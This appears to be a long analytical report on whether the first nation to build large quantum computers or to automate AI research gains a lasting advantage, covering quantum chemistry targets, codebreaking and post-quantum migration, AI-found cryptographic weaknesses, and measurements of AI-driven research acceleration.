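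In one of the largest demonstrations, announced on July 30, 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits. It used 468 T gates and took about 15 minutes, according to the university's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*. Jay Gambetta, director of IBM Research, said "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era", meaning that the machine had done a calculation that was impractical for classical computers.

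The underlying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes drawing random samples from the output of a scrambled quantum program. This tests the hardware, and the samples have no other use. The team used extra qubits to check for errors and discarded every run that failed a check. In the current version of the experiment, about four runs in 10,000 survived. That rate is tolerable for a short program, but longer programs have more errors, and eventually almost no run survives. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

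About two weeks after the announcement, Manabe and colleagues reproduced the original calculation classically, taking 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors to compute the exact probability of each of the 2,051 samples that IBM had published. They estimated that drawing samples of the same quality would take about 11 minutes on that hardware, less time than the quantum computer had needed. Their method exploited the fact that IBM's qubits formed an open chain. IBM's team then closed the chain into a ring and ran a new version with 64 logical qubits and 314 T gates, which Manabe and colleagues found their method could not handle. The claim of quantum advantage may therefore survive, but only for the second experiment and only until someone finds a better classical method.

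*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) offers a better measure of progress than qubit counts, namely the largest standard program that a machine can run successfully. The team, from Sandia National Laboratories, Quantinuum and elsewhere, found that without error correction, Helios managed 1,504 operations, Willow 216 and an IBM machine 204. With full error correction, Helios managed 40 operations on four logical qubits, at about five operations per second. Useful problems such as modelling a complex catalyst would take several hundred million operations by the same measure. At their recent pace of improvement, uncorrected machines would get there between 2050 and 2070, but physical error rates will probably stop them sooner. Error correction is the way around that limit, but the first corrected programs are still smaller than the uncorrected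 ones.

### The 2028 machine

The U.S. Department of Energy has now put money behind its 2028 target. Its $215 million competition will reward teams that demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits, with bonuses at 150 and 200, according to FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. The machines are supposed to perform hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations. That compares as follows with the state of the art and with FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that has become the standard target for quantum chemistry:

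| | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Helios with full error correction, 2026 | 4 | 40 |
| Energy Department's goal for 2028 | 100 to 200 | hundreds of millions |
| FeMoco's lowest energy | 1,459 | 1 billion Toffoli gates |

The operation counts are only roughly comparable, because a Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, takes several T gates. But even a machine that met the goal in full would have at most about a seventh of the logical qubits that FeMoco needs. Breaking standard encryption would take 1,399 logical qubits, almost as many as FeMoco.

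The 2028 machine could be useful for simpler models of materials. In the Fermi–Hubbard model, electrons hop between the points of a grid and repel each other when they meet. Physicists use it to study high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures far below freezing but unusually high for superconductors. Each point needs two qubits, so 100 to 200 logical qubits could represent a grid of at most 50 to 100 points, and somewhat fewer after setting aside qubits for the calculation itself. Several classical methods already give matching results for many properties of such grids at rest. It is harder to calculate how the electrons move after a disturbance, and physicists might learn something new about that motion from a machine of this size.

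Ivezic (2026) pointed out in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* that the department has named eight scientific problems on which to judge the machines but has published no benchmarks, so outsiders cannot easily tell in advance whether the machines will be worth having. The goal is also ambitious, because a machine with 100 logical qubits by 2028 would arrive a year before Quantinuum's date for its first fully fault-tolerant computer.

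### Catalysts, batteries and superconductors

FeMoco interests chemists because bacteria use it to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at room temperature. Industry makes ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, which uses more than 1 percent of the world's energy. Optimists hope that an accurate simulation would show how FeMoco works and help chemists design a better catalyst.

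The estimated number of gates needed for the calculation has fallen quickly. In 2017 Markus Reiher and colleagues estimated around 10¹⁴ T gates. The current estimate is a billion Toffoli gates, equivalent to about 4 billion T gates, which is more than 10,000 times fewer. Better algorithms have done as much as better hardware to make the calculation more feasible, and they could make the 2028 machine more useful than today's estimates suggest.

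But chemists using ordinary computers have improved their algorithms too. In January 2026, *Classical solution of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy and its implications*, from Garnet Chan's group at the California Institute of Technology, reported the lowest energy of the standard model of FeMoco, calculated on ordinary computers. A quantum computer could still check that answer and handle the later stages of the reaction, but it would no longer be the first to solve this popular test problem for quantum computing. Even a complete understanding of the reaction might not make fertiliser cheaper, because bacteria also use a lot of energy to split nitrogen.

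Battery materials look harder to simulate. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulation of Materials Using Bloch Orbitals* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023) estimates that simulating a lithium nickel oxide cathode, the part of the battery that takes up lithium as it discharges, would take thousands of days even on a large error-corrected machine. Newer algorithms may have cut that figure, but a calculation that takes years is no use to an engineer comparing dozens of materials.

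Superconductors are the most promising subject for an early quantum computer because the models are simple. *Improved Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulation of Condensed-Phase Correlated Electrons via Trotterization* (Kivlichan, Gidney and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a few hundred thousand physical qubits would be enough for cases that classical computers can't feasibly solve. Quantinuum has started a project on one such model, the Fermi–Hubbard model, with the energy company GE Vernova, which hopes for lighter generators and cables that carry more power. But the model leaves out most of the chemistry of real materials. Solving it would help to explain why some of them superconduct, but researchers would still have to find a better superconductor.

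### From faster simulation to faster discovery

High-temperature superconductors show how little a discovery can change at first. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first of them at IBM in 1986, by experiment, without a theory that predicted it. Forty years later the materials are still brittle and expensive to make into wire, and most power grids don't use them. Better simulation might have helped researchers find the materials sooner, but it would have helped much less with making them into wire.

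When the White House launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that an advanced material took 10 to 20 years to get from discovery to market. Suppose a project takes 15 years, and three of them go on work that a perfect simulation could replace. Even if a quantum computer ran that simulation instantly, the project would still take 12 years, because someone has to make the material, test how it ages and build a factory. Development would be at most 1.25 times as fast.

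This calculation assumes the same project done faster. Optimists can fairly object that good simulations might let chemists start with a much better candidate, or find a material that trial and error would never have reached, and the gain could be far larger than a few years. It is less clear that quantum computers are the best tool for this. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind used an AI model called GNoME to predict about 380,000 stable new crystals, and other laboratories had by then independently made only 736 of them. A shortage of candidates was not holding those laboratories back. AI models trained on accurate calculations also give similar answers almost instantly, so a quantum computer may be more useful for producing their training data than for competing with them. The Energy Department plans to connect its quantum machines to AI systems and supercomputers in one facility.

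The time each calculation takes also limits how much a head start helps. Proctor and colleagues take five days as a reasonable running time for FeMoco. A country with the only capable machine and a six-month lead could run about 36 such calculations before its rival began, perhaps enough to map one complicated reaction. Its chemists would then need years in the laboratory to turn the result into a catalyst, and the rival would have its own machine for most of that time.

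## Codebreaking: the clearest prize for arriving first

The first nation to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer large enough to break today's public-key encryption could read messages that other governments thought were safe and forge signatures that their computers accept, while its rivals could do neither. No scientific use of quantum computers offers such an immediate advantage. But rivals can defend themselves before the machine exists, with software that runs on the computers they already own, and the more of them do so, the smaller the first nation's advantage becomes.

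### What public-key encryption protects

Two computers that want to communicate privately first have to agree on a secret key, usually over a line that others can listen to. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. Each computer creates a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but with the best published methods an ordinary computer would need longer than the age of the universe to work out the private key from the public one. Once the two computers share a secret key, they use it to encrypt their messages with a faster "symmetric" cipher such as AES.

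Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. A software company signs an update with its private key, and a phone uses the public key to check that the update is genuine before installing it.

Most systems use one of two kinds of public-key cryptography. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and gets the same security from much shorter keys. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists what depends on elliptic curves, including web traffic, encrypted messaging, software updates, electronic passports, remote access to cloud servers and most cryptocurrencies.

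An attacker who recovers a private key used to agree on secrets can read new messages and any old ones that someone recorded. An attacker who recovers a signing key can forge new signatures, but only until the owner replaces the key. AES would remain secure, because the best known quantum attack on it, Grover's search, gives a quadratic speedup that doubling the key length cancels out.

### How Shor's algorithm recovers a key

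In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, found a way to turn factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. The number 15 is small enough to show how it works:

1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7. Its powers leave the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on when divided by 15. The sequence repeats every four steps, so its period is 4.
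2. The fourth power of 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
3. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of its factors. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

At least half of the possible starting numbers work, so a few attempts are enough. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period. RSA usually uses numbers of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and the period can have hundreds of digits, so running through the sequence until it repeats would take far too long.

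A quantum computer prepares a combination of a huge number of exponents and computes the remainder for all of them in one run. Measuring the remainder leaves only the exponents that produce it. If the remainder is 4 in the example above, those are 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, each four apart. Measuring the exponent now would return one of them at random and wouldn't reveal the spacing, so the program first applies a quantum Fourier transform, a larger relative of the Hadamard gate in Deutsch's example. Every remaining exponent then contributes to the weight of every possible outcome. These contributions cancel for most outcomes but add up for the few that match the spacing. The measurement returns one of those few, and an ordinary computer can usually work out the period from it.

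A version of the same method finds the repeating pattern in elliptic-curve keys. These keys are shorter, typically 256 bits, which made them attractive for phones and chips but also makes the calculation smaller and the keys easier for a quantum computer to break.

### How large the machine has to be

The estimated size of a codebreaking machine has fallen enormously, mostly through better algorithms and error correction. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues put it at about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå brought it down to 20 million in 2019, and in 2025 Gidney got it below one million by using more economical arithmetic and packing idle logical qubits more tightly. Two papers from March 2026 lowered it again, this time for elliptic curves:

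| Year | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA, 2,000 bits | about 1 billion | about a day |
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | under 1 million | under a week |
| 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | under 500,000 superconducting qubits | 18 to 23 minutes |
| 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 26,000 neutral atoms | about 10 days |
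| 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | about 10,000 neutral atoms | up to about 3 years |

Babbush and colleagues, including Gidney, made the superconducting estimate. They found two ways to run the attack, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. Each Toffoli gate has to wait about 10 microseconds for the control electronics to react, and the team added 50% for other delays, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. They assume a much larger version of Google's present chips, in which each qubit connects to four neighbours and about one operation in a thousand fails. The best earlier estimate for elliptic curves was about 9 million qubits.

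The neutral-atom estimate is less conservative. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of qubits by using error-correcting codes that need only about three physical qubits to store each logical one, where the usual codes need hundreds. These codes have to link distant qubits, which is possible with neutral atoms because lasers can move them. The team, several of whom work for the neutral-atom company Oratomic, assumed that one round of error checking takes a millisecond, but in recent experiments it took several. They also had to extrapolate the codes' failure rates, which are too low to simulate directly.

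Experimenters have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms and, in a separate experiment, trapped more than 6,000 without computing with them. Going from there to 26,000 atoms may be easier than going from about a hundred superconducting qubits to half a million. But the atom-based machine would also have to keep calculating for ten days, and error-corrected machines like Quantinuum's can still run only short calculations before they fail.

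A slow machine would also limit how much its owner could read. At 18 minutes per key, the superconducting machine could recover about 29,000 keys a year, while the atomic one, at ten days per key, could recover 36. Web browsers now usually agree on a fresh key for every connection, so a recovered key often decrypts only one connection. Babbush and colleagues note that shortcuts for attacking several keys together would increase these numbers, but not enough to decrypt internet traffic in bulk. The first owner of a codebreaking machine would have to choose its targets, and would probably start with keys that protect a great deal, such as those that sign widely used software.

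### Collecting now and decrypting later

A government can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it has a quantum computer that can decrypt them. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, warned in a statement that CBS News quoted in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information."

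Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test for whether this matters. Let x be the number of years a secret must be kept, y the number of years it takes to replace the vulnerable encryption, and z the number of years until someone has a codebreaking machine. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early.

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages have to stay secret for 10 years, it needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and the machine arrives in 8. The ministry sends its last unprotected message in year 5, and that message is sensitive until year 15. The machine's owner can read it from year 8, so it is exposed for 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 years. Even if the ministry replaced its encryption overnight, the messages it had just sent would be exposed from year 8 to year 10. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to finish the replacement two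 years ago.

For signatures, x is close to zero, because a forgery made in year 8 is useless if everyone stopped trusting the old keys in year 7. A company that needs 5 years to replace its signing keys is therefore safe as long as it starts soon. This is one reason engineers have replaced key agreement first.

Old messages are valuable mainly when they contain information that changes slowly, such as weapon designs or the identities of agents. Last year's troop movements are worth much less. If a rival recorded the same traffic and builds its own machine two years later, it can read the same messages, so the first nation has them to itself for only those two years.

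### A defence that needs no quantum computer

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist quantum computers. It relies on mathematical problems in which nobody has found a pattern that Shor's algorithm could use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the US government, published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, handles key agreement and is already widely used. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage support it (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Countries with no quantum programme can download the same software.

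Codebreaking is an unusual prize because its value falls as potential victims prepare, and they can prepare without entering the race. If every government had replaced its encryption before the first codebreaking quantum computer ran, its owner could read only messages recorded before the change and data on any systems that had been missed.

In practice, many systems won't be migrated in time. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old encryption, and many devices have it built in, where their owners can't easily change it. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27 percent of companies will have the necessary precautions in place in time. Some targets can't migrate at all. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins sit in dormant accounts that a quantum computer could open, many of them dormant because their owners have lost the keys.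 The coins are worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and only the first thief can take them. But a sudden sale would probably crash the price, and Bitcoin's users could agree to destroy the coins before anyone steals them.

American deadlines cover only part of the problem. In the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), one of the two June orders, Trump told federal agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The previous deadline was 2035, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). The remaining federal systems still have until 2035 under a White House budget office memo, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

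The order doesn't cover the most sensitive military and intelligence networks, which have their own rules. From January 1, 2027, agencies may buy only quantum-resistant equipment for these networks, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. A proposed rule would bind federal contractors by the end of 2030. The order offers companies that run power grids, banks or hospitals help with their plans but sets them no deadline, and it gives foreign governments only encouragement. The safety of American secrets that an ally stores or transmits therefore depends on the ally's encryption.

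Mosca's test shows how long the later switching dates could leave secrets exposed. If a codebreaking machine arrives at the end of 2032 and a secret has to last ten years, the last unprotected message from a high-priority system, sent at the end of 2030, will be exposed for eight years, until the end of 2040. Messages from a system that switches only in 2035 will be exposed until 2045.

### How much a hidden machine would add

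A nation that kept its machine secret would hold its advantage longer, because its rivals would feel less urgency to replace their encryption. If a country secretly built one at the end of 2030, it could read new messages from slow-moving federal offices for up to five years. If it announced its success, many of those offices would hurry to replace their encryption, and it might lose that access within a year or two. Either way, it could decrypt the messages it had already recorded.

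A hidden codebreaking advantage can last for years, even after people publicly suspect it. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate weakness.

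Hiding a quantum computer would be harder. A machine with half a million superconducting qubits would need specialised factories, large refrigerators and hundreds of experts, many of whom would have to stop publishing at the same time. Rival intelligence agencies would probably notice. A machine with 26,000 atoms could fit in an ordinary laboratory building, so secrecy gets easier as estimates of the required size fall. Acting on decrypted messages can also reveal that a code has been broken, a problem that Allied codebreakers faced throughout the Second World War.

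More importantly, defenders are already acting without proof that a codebreaking quantum computer exists. The American deadlines rest on published estimates, and a government that follows them gets most of the protection even if China is hiding its best work, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission presumes it is. Secrecy therefore helps an attacker mostly against targets that would act only on an emergency warning.

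Codebreaking methods are becoming more secret than the quantum computers that would run them. Babbush and colleagues withheld the design of their attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that they have a design of the stated size without seeing it. They had previously published such work in full, but now think the risk of helping attackers is too great. A follower has to rediscover how to make the attack that small, but it knows that this can be done, which helps it decide whether to keep looking.

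### AI finds weaknesses too

Until 2026, the obvious way to break modern encryption was to build a quantum computer. AI has since begun to find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, some of which an attacker could exploit on ordinary machines. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

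The next discovery concerned post-quantum encryption that is already in use. On November 16 Anthropic privately sent cryptographers results found by an internal Claude research model, and on November 30 it published them in four papers. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a large system of equations with small random errors. The equations are easy to solve with the secret and very hard to solve without it. Structured lattices arrange the numbers in a pattern, which makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use them, and cryptographers had long worried that the pattern might help an attacker.

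The new algorithm does exploit it. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly like n^log n, where n is the size of each patterned block. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the number of steps by about two million. An exponential attack would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed.

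But the standards increase security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, and the new method works poorly with extra blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. By comparison, NIST wanted the smallest version of ML-KEM to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break.

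The group recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum standards, because far smaller quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic curves. It also advised combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace one scheme quickly. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them, though they are less efficient. Even so, if most of the world moves to structured lattices and one nation then secretly finds a practical attack, the prize for codebreaking will grow again.

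### The warning of December 2

On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Its new reason was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They also predicted that such AI capabilities would spread to criminals and American adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

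The two announcements can both be right, though some readers thought they contradicted each other. An attack that few can carry out today is not a widespread threat, but it is an excellent reason to protect messages that must stay secret for years. The warning wasn't about lattices. A US official said it concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried *The Wall Street Journal*'s report.

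Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, that they had told the government promptly, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Nobody involved has said publicly which systems are weak or how much computing an attack would take.

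*The New York Times* had reported in the meantime that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's dealings with the laboratories to a secret system of regulation. *It's About Keeping It From You* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan summary of VandeHei's reporting, adds that the companies haven't broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. It isn't clear whether they have stopped the research. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took their statement as a sign that the tests were continuing.

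### What an undisclosed discovery would be worth to a state

A state that had made such a discovery itself could have kept it secret. If the method worked on ordinary computers, the state could have started decrypting the messages it had recorded at once, without waiting years for a quantum machine. It would also have had no special machine to hide, only busier data centres. But its own networks would have been vulnerable to anyone who made the same discovery, and moving them to new encryption in a hurry could have alerted others.

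The United States instead told everyone to upgrade. Chinese engineers can read the NSA's notice too, so it reduced any value the discoveries had for American spies. Publishing it was probably still the right choice, because the United States has so many vulnerable systems of its own. The decision also suggests that officials expected others to make the same discoveries.

Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, both using AI models that other laboratories may match before long. If they found the same weaknesses, a state that had found them first could have counted on only a short period before others knew too. The evidence is limited, since both companies are American and use similar methods, and neither has said whether their discoveries overlap.

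Theft could shorten that period further. A country that steals the plans for a quantum computer still has to build it, whereas a stolen mathematical method may fit in a single file and work on any large enough data centre. US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it, according to Freedom Bunker's summary. Suspending the research would leave less to steal, but Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the two companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

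How long a secret codebreaking method stays useful depends on how soon its targets replace their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and to finish their critical systems sooner. Someone who had the method today could use it against their new traffic for about seven months at most. It could keep working against the slowest federal offices until 2035.

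## How far AI is speeding up research

AI companies already use their models to build better models, so the argument for a sudden jump in knowledge is much stronger for AI than for quantum computing. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as they had before, probably because AI did a growing share of the research. People who expect the first nation to win usually think this speedup will keep compounding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI can do most AI research, the gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. That follows only if the growth rate itself keeps rising, because under steady exponential growth a follower stays behind by the same multiple.

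### The feedback loop and r

A model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up the team building its successor, and a better successor speeds the team up more. But improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combine these two effects in a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A model that is twice as efficient does the same work on half as many chips.

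Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the research done each month. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but AI now works twice as fast, so it takes the same time. Progress is then exponential. If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes only 1.78 times as much work (2^(1/1.2)), which AI finishes in 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes six months, the rest go as follows:

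| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 7 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 4 months | 2 days | 15 months |

In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range includes both a feedback loop that stalls almost at once and one that runs away within about a year. In their model, automating AI research had roughly a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and roughly a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same time.

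The estimates of r are so uncertain because researchers made them by comparing past efficiency gains in fields such as image recognition with the growth of the workforce. Computing power was also growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from people. The table also does not account for duplicated work among researchers, and it assumes that software can become a thousand times more efficient without reaching a limit.

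### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best measurement of the loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

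The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. On such an index, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line. METR found that the line for Anthropic's models had been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

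Some of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, put the acceleration at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure also changes with the method. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gives 1.4. The 1.4 could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its rivals do.

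For the race between nations, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from scaling up training compute faster. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that models will soon contribute more on their own.

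METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR has good reason to be sceptical, because programmers in its 2025 trial, which randomly allowed or banned AI on their tasks, took 19 percent longer with AI but believed that it had made them faster. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that newer tools cut task time by 18 percent for programmers from the original group and 4 percent for new recruits. Both results were compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain may be much higher because some programmers avoided tasks that they would have had to do without AI.

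Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would show rivals how to go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the index scores, but not most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure.

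### Is AI the cause?

Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from adopting reasoning models a year after OpenAI did, rather than from AI assistants. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, about the same increase as Anthropic's. No one credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

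Anthropic's progress may instead have combined a single jump with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a sudden gain with Mythos, Anthropic's largest kind of model, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's own analysis counts against a jump alone. But the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reported that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

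METR's explanation is still the most plausible one for the present pace, because METR saw the internal data and had already allowed for other causes in 2025. The competing explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic got a one-time boost from a new technique, its trend line should stay straight at the steeper slope, and rivals that adopt the technique should progress just as fast. If AI is driving the acceleration, the line should bend upward again as each new model speeds up the research. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

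### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

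Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold, and on November 10 it said in an amended stock market filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So Anthropic's statement is mostly a forecast, while METR's estimate describes the past year. The two comparisons also use different baselines, and a doubling from the average rate of March 2024 to October 2025 is not necessarily a doubling from the fastest sustained rate before that.

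METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier judgments of its own speed. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave Anthropic too little support for calling the risks of automated research very low, though METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence. In November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its progress is speeding up. But companies are legally answerable for what they tell investors, and METR's data also point to a speed-up.

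### What the models can do at work

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI. In *Research acceleration*, a November report, OpenAI estimated that its AI agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

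The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. They are still weak at planning experiments and judging which results matter. Some of their work looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

A success rate of 46 percent is also a poor guide to how much work researchers can hand over without checking. Naam argues that a more useful measure is the length of task an agent completes four times out of five. From the companies' data, Naam estimates this at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and says that forecasts based on public tests were 33 and 41 times as long. One reason for the gap is that test designers choose tidy problems with clear answers. AI could still be contributing substantially, because a researcher can run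 several agents at once and discard the failures. But Naam's figures make it unlikely that agents will replace research teams as soon as the test scores alone suggest.

### Where a computer can check the answer

The most striking results of 2026 outside AI research are in mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

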